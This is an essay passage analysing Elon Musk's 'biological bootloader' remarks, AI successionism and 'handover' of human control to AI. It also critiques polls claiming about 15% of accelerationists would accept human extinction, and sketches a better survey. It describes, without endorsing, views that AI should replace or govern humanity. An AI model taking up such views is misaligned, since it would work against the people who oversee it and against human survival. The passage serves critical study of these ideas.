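In October 2026 Elon Musk, who is not one of e/acc's founders, wrote a sentence that many readers took as an endorsement of human replacement. It used a metaphor he had been repeating for twelve years, which compares humans to a bootloader, the small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then hands over control. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* traces the comparison to a tweet of 3 August 2014, in which Musk wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, and added that this was looking increasingly probable.

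In those years Musk was arguing about the same subject with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. He retold the story in an interview with the magazine Tablet, released on 1 December 2026 and translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) ("Musk's latest interview"). Musk used to stay at Page's house once or twice a month, and they often discussed AI. At Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley, he told Page that they had to make sure humans, and not only machine consciousness, would still exist. Page called him a speciesist, someone who unfairly favours his own species. Musk asked which side Page was on. He says this was the last straw, and that he helped found OpenAI so that at least one important laboratory would care about humanity's future.

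This is Musk's account, given more than a decade later, and he now competes with both Google and OpenAI. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue, presented Page's position more favorably in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. According to Tegmark, Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. That is close to e/acc's optimism. Page expected a good result, which is different from wanting people to die, though Musk's question about what should happen to people was fair.

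Musk's tone then changed, though his forecast stayed much the same. In April 2025, he wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence", according to Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*, and no longer mentioned hoping otherwise. That July, while presenting a new version of his company's chatbot Grok, he said AI would probably be good for humanity. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that he also said he would want to be there to see it even if it wasn't.

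By 2026 Musk was treating the loss of human control as settled. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*, reports that he told The Economist in July that AI would exceed human intelligence within five years and that people would no longer be in charge within ten. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk did not seem very concerned about whether humans survive, provided that the AIs are conscious and intelligent. Mowshowitz had made a similar but stronger charge against Verdon.

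President Trump issued an order renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". On 4 October, Musk adopted the term and agreed to rename one of his companies to match, as Pearl (2026) describes in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'*. A user pointed out that Musk had been calling it that since 2014. Musk replied early on 5 October with the famous post, which said that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

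More than five million people saw Musk's statement. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions. The psychologist Gary Marcus called it terrifying that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines". Another psychologist, Geoffrey Miller, wrote that Musk's endgame was finally clear. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, summarized Musk's recent posts as the claim that people are building a successor species, and asked Andreessen and another accelerationist whether they agreed. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) was more restrained. It reported that Musk now described an outcome he had once warned about as a possible success, while still warning about the risks of AI.

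The restrained reading fits the words better. In 2014 Musk hoped that humanity was *not just* a bootloader. In 2026 he described what would count as success if it was one. He didn't write what should happen to people afterwards, though a quick reply about a name is unlikely to contain a complete theory of value. Still, he had once founded a laboratory because his friend didn't care enough about human survival, so readers might have expected him to mention it.

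He did so twice in the following weeks. On 20 October, in a conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson that Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) also translated, he said that people can't expect to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. He thought it might treat them as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance and mostly leaving them alone. He hoped to build AI that loves truth and is curious about everything, because it would find human civilization too interesting to destroy.

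Relying on a machine's curiosity to keep humans alive is risky. Biologists are curious about mice, and they dissect them. A curious machine might also learn all it wanted about humanity from our records, or keep only a few thousand of us for study. To protect the people now alive, it would have to care about what they want.

In the Tablet interview, according to Huxiu, Musk said he expects digital intelligence to outweigh biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more. He still wants humans to remain as a last safeguard for it, because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, while humans are known to be hardy and well adapted to the Earth. This is consistent with the bootloader metaphor, since a computer that crashes needs its bootloader again to restart.

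This is a surprisingly cold reason for keeping people. It makes them valuable as a backup, and it would stop applying once the machines were reliable enough to restart themselves. If Musk had given no other reason, Marcus would have been close to right.

But Musk also said his favorite future is the one in the Culture novels. He sees their machines as friendly guardians that help people flourish, though Buterin thinks they keep people as pets. Musk also recalled with approval a proposal from a safety conference in Puerto Rico that AI should maximize all humanity's freedom of action. This resembles the computer scientists' idea of empowerment, except that the machine would keep people's options open instead of its own. Someone who valued people only as a backup would have no reason to hold either preference.

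In the same interview, Musk compared many people to scripted video game characters who can talk about only one thing (Wilkins, 2026, *Elon Musk Says Common People Are Just NPCs With Limited Dialogue Trees*). The interviewer suggested that this might be a reason to welcome a deeper and more articulate superintelligence. Musk agreed that machines already converse better than most people, but he didn't say that they deserve to take our place. He insisted that the people he was describing are "definitely human".

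Musk says that humans should survive but will not be in charge. That differs from replacement, but it doesn't guarantee their survival, because people who have lost control can't make sure that the machines keep protecting them. He accuses Page of not caring whether people survive, yet his own plan, like Page's, makes their survival depend on how machines treat them.

### "AI successionism" and what it leaves out

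During 2026 journalists began to use the term "AI successionism" for the view that AI should take humanity's place. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes Sigal Samuel of Vox, who defines AI successionists as people who think AI is "our rightful heir" and the next step in cosmic evolution. They think AIs could become morally better than humans, so it would be wrong to keep them down or even to align them with human values. They want people to hand the world over to AI, "Even if that means we go extinct."

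E/acc fits parts of this definition. Verdon and bayeslord present machine intelligence as the next step in a cosmic process, and Verdon's defence of free speech for chatbots suggests that he would dislike suppressing them. But the *Notes* do not argue that machines will be morally better than people, and bayeslord denied that the movement opposed alignment. Neither man wrote that people should hand over the world even if they went extinct as a result.

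Land fits the definition badly for the opposite reason. He accepts human extinction but has little interest in who the rightful heir is, because he thinks capital takes over without needing anyone's permission or following rules that humans recognize.

Émile Torres, the philosopher who wrote about e/acc for Truthdig, objects that the term is too narrow. Torres argues that many technologists reject AI successionism but still expect other beings to replace biological humans. They want those beings to be people who have merged with machines or copied their minds into computers. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist. If journalists write only about those who want separate machines to replace us, readers will assume that everyone else in the industry wants humanity to continue.

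Torres's examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Altman has argued that people will have to merge with machines to survive superintelligence, and he signed up with a company that hopes to preserve customers' brains so that someone can digitize them later. Amodei has written that digital copies of human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", though he also warns of the risks. Torres puts Yudkowsky in the same group. If that is right, the dispute between Yudkowsky and Verdon is partly about which successors are acceptable, not only whether there should be any.

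The objection identifies a real gap in the vocabulary. It also helps in understanding e/acc, whose founders wrote of moving consciousness into new materials rather than starting again with something unrelated. Verdon's talk of augmenting ourselves fits the merging of people and machines at least as well as it fits replacement by AI, which a reader looking only for AI successionism would miss.

"Pro-extinctionist" is also a misleading label for Amodei. Torres acknowledges that Amodei would probably never say that biological humans should die out, but argues that they would die out anyway, because posthumans would find them useless and want the resources they consume. Torres may be right, but this is a prediction about the consequences of Amodei's hopes, and Amodei might sincerely disagree with it. Calling him a pro-extinctionist on that basis is the same mistake as calling everyone in e/acc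 one because you expect their machines to kill us.

The prediction is uncertain. A rich posthuman civilization could keep ordinary people alive on a tiny fraction of its energy, and if it cared about them at all, using that energy would hardly matter. A civilization that didn't care might not spare even that much, so Torres's argument is strongest against people who have no plan for making posthumans care.

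Torres also criticizes plans in which machines take over the government but nobody dies or has to change. In an open letter in October 2026, the writer Scott Alexander supported taking time to make superintelligence safe, but warned that a permanent ban would leave humanity in "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". He pointed to the plan *AI 2040*, in which, as Torres describes it, people willingly give all power to virtuous machines. Torres replies that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want this, and that trying to impose it could lead to war.

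That number is a guess, and people's opinions might change if the machines proved trustworthy. But the point about consent is good and applies to e/acc, Musk and Alexander. Replacing someone with a digital copy because she asked for it is very different from replacing her because she was in the way. In Yudkowsky's imagined statement, the machines transform only humans who request it. A movement that wants to move minds out of biology needs a rule like that, and has to explain who would protect the people who refuse.

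## How many self-described accelerationists would put growth above human survival

Nobody has a good estimate. The only figure in circulation comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote in December 2023 that surveys showed "perhaps roughly 15%" of people with e/acc in their Twitter profiles endorsing the position he attributed to Verdon, that human extinction would be a good outcome.

Mowshowitz didn't give the surveys' wording, dates or sample sizes, and nobody seems to have published the surveys in a form others could check, so the figure is second-hand. There appears to be no later survey of self-described accelerationists. Perhaps the closest is *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, from August 2025, but its voters were mostly effective altruists, the people e/acc's founders had set out to mock. Only 27 people voted on which personal actions, such as working in an AI laboratory, are acceptable.

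The missing wording matters because it could greatly change people's answers. The journalist Io Dodds wrote in The Independent about meeting a supporter who sees replacement by machines as evolution and rejects the word "extinction". That person might well say yes if asked about welcoming our successors but no if asked about accepting human extinction.

### How far wrong the 15% could be

Suppose that 100 people answered and 15 of them endorsed the position. If a pollster had drawn them at random from everyone with the label, the usual margin of error would be:

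1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 100) ≈ 0.07

p is the share who said yes and n is the number of answers. The factor 1.96 makes the range wide enough to contain the true share in about 95 of every 100 such polls. The true share would then probably lie between 8% and 22%. With 10,000 answers, the margin would shrink to 0.7 percentage points.

People who ignore a poll cause more trouble, because they may differ from the people who answer it. If r is the fraction who answer and q is the unknown share of the silent who hold the view, then:

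true share = r × p + (1 − r) × q

If a fifth of label-holders answered, the true share is 0.03 + 0.8q, where q is the share of non-respondents who hold the view. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 83%, and collecting 10,000 answers at the same response rate wouldn't narrow that range. The extremes are far-fetched, but the true share would be 9% if non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to hold the view, and 27% if they were twice as likely. Both seem quite possible. Persuading four-fifths of label-holders to answer would narrow the range to 12% to 32%.

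A little evidence suggests which way non-response might bias the result. Wolf Tivy wrote in Palladium that when he asked accelerationists how anyone would control advanced AI, he found many of them cheerful and incurious. The people who engaged with the details either feared AI or were what he calls "honest extinctionists". If extinctionists are also more willing to answer polls, the 15% figure is too high.

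People who work in AI have a reason to keep quiet, though. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, describes how Michael Druggan expressed accelerationist opinions on X while working for Musk's xAI. Druggan soon announced that he no longer worked there because of posts about "my stance on AI philosophy". Anyone who remembers that might hesitate to say they put growth above human survival, even in an anonymous poll.

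Self-selection can greatly change poll results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with 1,321 AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%, while the audience's median was in the 40% to 60% band. Self-selection can't explain the whole gap, because the wording differed slightly and AI had advanced a lot between the two surveys. Still, people who attend an event about AI risk are a poor guide to people in general, and the same must be true of people who choose to vote in a social media poll about human extinction.

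Joking is also a serious problem for any attempt to count sincere believers, because the movement itself began partly as a joke. In 2023 the newsletter Studio Dirt collected Twitter users' jibes about the label, including one that called it "pronouns for tech people". Pollsters get joke answers even from ordinary voters. When Public Policy Polling asked Americans in 2013 whether shape-shifting reptilian people control the world, 4% said yes.

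False answers like these distort a small share much more than a large one. If only 2% of self-described accelerationists really would accept human extinction, all of them admit it, and just 5% of the others say yes for fun or by mistake, the poll will show about 7%, more than three times the true share. If a tenth of all respondents to the 2023 surveys said yes as a joke, a result of 15% would mean fewer than 6% of the serious respondents held the view.

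The label has also changed its meaning and probably its membership. Some people adopted it as part of their identity. Daniel Bashir, an engineer interviewed by Studio Dirt, noticed that those most attached to the movement tied their identities to being "builders" or founders. After the 2024 election, many people used the term simply for deregulation. The share of accelerationists who would accept extinction could therefore have changed even if nobody changed their mind. For example, if 150 of a hypothetical 1,000 label-holders in 2023 would accept extinction, and half of the other 850 then dropped the label, the share would rise from 15% to 26%. It would fall if new members joined who only wanted fewer rules.

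The 15% figure is weak evidence. The true share of accelerationists who would sacrifice humanity could be close to zero or around a quarter. The figure does count mildly against the idea that most of them would, since a poll that attracted extremists and jokers would be more likely to overstate the share than understate it.

### People who say they would accept replacement

The view extends beyond a few founders' posts. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its organizer, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, wanted to discuss a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. He told the audience that it would be silly to try to preserve the human species as it is. Attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and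 think tanks that influence American AI policy.

Sigal Samuel, who reported on the event for Vox, found less agreement among the guests than its theme suggests. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said he hoped to merge humans with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution. He said only a select group would survive the change. A researcher from a major AI company was content for no humans to survive, reasoning that the human spirit would live on in machines trained on human writing. Other guests were transhumanists who wanted some version of humanity to continue.

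The researcher came close to the priority claim, although he took comfort in what the machines would inherit from us, not in growth itself. His presence shows that someone with this view can work at a leading laboratory, but not how many do, because Faggella had invited people for their interest in the subject. When Brad Carson, a former congressman, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". If Faggella was right, the room was a very unusual sample. Samuel nevertheless concludes that the view is becoming highly influential. That may be true, since a few well-placed people can have a lot of influence, but it wouldn't show that the view is common.

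Journalists have found other examples. In a Wall Street Journal essay that Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* discusses, David A. Price calls people in AI who are relaxed about machines surpassing us "cheerful apocalyptics". AI Frontiers quotes Rich Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, on whether it would matter if AI caused human extinction. Sutton replied that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK." This is one of the clearest answers anyone has given, but it depends on that condition, and the best universe needn't be the one with the most energy use or intelligence.

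### Estimates for people who work in AI

According to AI Frontiers, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that about 5% of AI professionals think AI will be fitter for survival than humans, so people should accept extinction as the usual fate of a species. He estimates that about 10% think AI will be morally superior and the universe will be better if it replaces us entirely.

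Only the view of the 5% resembles the accelerationist argument from nature. The 10% reason from morality, and AI Frontiers attributes their view to total utilitarianism. The two groups add up to 15% if nobody belongs to both, but this doesn't corroborate Mowshowitz's figure, because he was describing people with a tag in their Twitter profiles and Critch was describing a profession. Critch's numbers are also one informed person's impressions rather than a count.

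The share of AI professionals who hold a view also can't be converted into the share of accelerationists who hold it. If 50 of 1,000 professionals held the view about fitness and 100 of the 1,000 called themselves accelerationists, anywhere from none to all of the 50 could be among those 100. The share of accelerationists who accept extinction for this reason could then be anything from zero to a half.

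A survey of how fast people want AI to develop is more informative, mainly because it included questions about their other beliefs. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, about artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. About 23% of the experts, and 36% of the small number from industry, wanted to develop more powerful and general systems as fast as possible.

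Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, so by the same arithmetic as before, the true share among everyone he contacted could be from 2% to 92%. The replies are more useful for showing which beliefs go together. Experts who wanted powerful AI sooner also tended to believe that future AIs will be tools with no goals of their own, that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks, and that anyone can switch off a system that misbehaves. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about switching AIs off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

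That is roughly what one would expect if most people who want faster AI development doubt the danger. Someone who thought machines should replace us wouldn't need to believe that we could switch them off. The sample is small, and experts who want faster development aren't necessarily accelerationists, but the finding is a reason to expect most self-described accelerationists to be optimists rather than extinctionists.

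### Handing over control is a different claim

Much higher numbers began to circulate in late 2026, but they are easy to misread. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) reports the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports "handover", or letting an AI direct humanity's future, and that support is even higher inside AI companies.

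Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, distinguishes handover from successionism. Under handover, people survive and perhaps live in comfort, but they no longer decide where civilization is going. Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for everyone to disappear if something better took our place, but doesn't think this view is common. Teslo writes that most people in these circles want humanity to survive.

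Some supporters of handover seem to hold the opposite of the priority claim. An employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that it was much better than what he feared most, "that we might all die". He was willing to give up human control for the sake of survival. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, suggests that many AI companies are in a similar position. He argues that their leaders know almost nobody wants handover but have no better plan for a world with superintelligent machines. The only alternative he considers no worse than handover is not building such machines.

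Handing control to AI may still be reckless, but counting everyone who supports it as someone who would put growth above human survival would make the total several times too high.

### What the public thinks

Ordinary Americans are much less willing to give up control. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked a nationally representative sample of just over 2,000 adults about futures that AI companies describe as successes. Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world* that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% took a negative view of a future run by AI, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. 58% said they would press a button to stop AI from advancing if they were offered one.

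These people were rejecting futures in which they survive. Presumably they would like extinction even less, though the published results don't cover that directly. The 59% figure doesn't mean that the other 41% would welcome rule by a superintelligence, because some people have no opinion. For example, 65% opposed a world without work, 20% favoured it and 15% were unsure.

Expecting extinction is also different from putting growth above survival. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic in September 2026, when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Some of the researchers put the odds at 10%, 20% or much higher. People who give high estimates usually mean them as warnings, and many work on preventing the disaster. Anthropic's head of alignment, for example, has put the probability above 10%.

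The same confusion can arise with The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Of the 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The 25% in the title are those who thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

"Don't care" is a poor description of that quarter, and nothing in their answers suggests approval. Voters could choose only two issues, and someone struggling to pay the rent may reasonably put prices and jobs first. Others may think voting won't make any difference to AI.

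These figures are a reason to be cautious about polling accelerationists. Roughly 7% of voters who thought AI would probably end humanity, or about 2% of all voters, put AI among their top two issues. Among all voters, 6% did, so expecting extinction made people hardly any more likely to treat AI as a leading issue. Many who expected it may have given that answer without thinking much about it or letting it affect their other beliefs. Twitter users who agree that growth matters more than humanity may have thought about it even less.

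### What a sound survey would ask

In a better survey, researchers would list the accounts that carry the label on a particular date, draw names at random, promise anonymity, and send reminders until most people had answered. They would need roughly 540 answers to measure a share of about 15% to within 3 percentage points. They would also ask when each person adopted the label and what it means to them, to distinguish supporters of deregulation from readers of Nick Land.

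Researchers should put the same questions to technology workers who don't use the label and to the general public. If 15% of accelerationists accepted human extinction and 14% of other technology workers did too, accepting it would have little to do with e/acc. The comparison would also expose some of the people who answered as a joke, as would an absurd question or two.

The questions themselves need to separate beliefs that a single question about extinction mixes together:

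| Question | What it tests | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Will energy use and intelligence keep growing for centuries, even if nobody campaigns for it? | The trend claim | Whether this would be good |
| Should people promote this growth because it makes human lives better? | The value claim, for people's sake | Whether growth has any value without people |
| Would this growth be good even if no conscious being benefited? | The value claim, for growth's own sake | Whether it matters more than human lives |
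| If the fastest growth would certainly kill everyone and leave only unconscious machines, should people still choose it over slower growth that kept everyone alive? | The priority claim | Very little, if the person is serious |
| Should they choose it if the machines would be conscious and happy? | Whether conscious experience outranks human survival | Whether growth matters for its own sake |

The fourth question needs the word "certainly" because without it, an optimist who doesn't believe anyone will die can say yes, and her answer will look the same as an extinctionist's. Researchers should also ask separately how likely respondents think such a disaster is, and whether it makes a difference if people agree to die out, for instance by choosing to become digital minds.

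A survey should ask each important question in more than one way. AI Impacts did this when it asked AI researchers about extinction in 2023. Its *FAQ* reports that the survey used four variations of the question, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. Answers that agree this closely are much easier to trust than an answer to a single wording. For accelerationists, one version could ask whether people should choose the fastest growth despite the deaths, and another whether they should slow down to prevent the deaths. Anyone who said yes to both would need a follow-up question or less weight in the results.

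Researchers could also ask how much risk of extinction people would accept, but some people might accept a risk in order to save lives. About 62 million people die each year, so roughly 620 million will die in the next decade, or 7.5% of everyone alive. Someone who thought superintelligence would prevent nearly all those deaths might accept a 5% risk of extinction to get it ten years sooner, purely to save as many living people as possible. They would be disregarding everyone who might be born later, and they may be wildly optimistic about medicine, but they wouldn't be putting growth above people. To identify such cases, researchers could ask whether the person would still accept the risk if the extra speed saved no lives.
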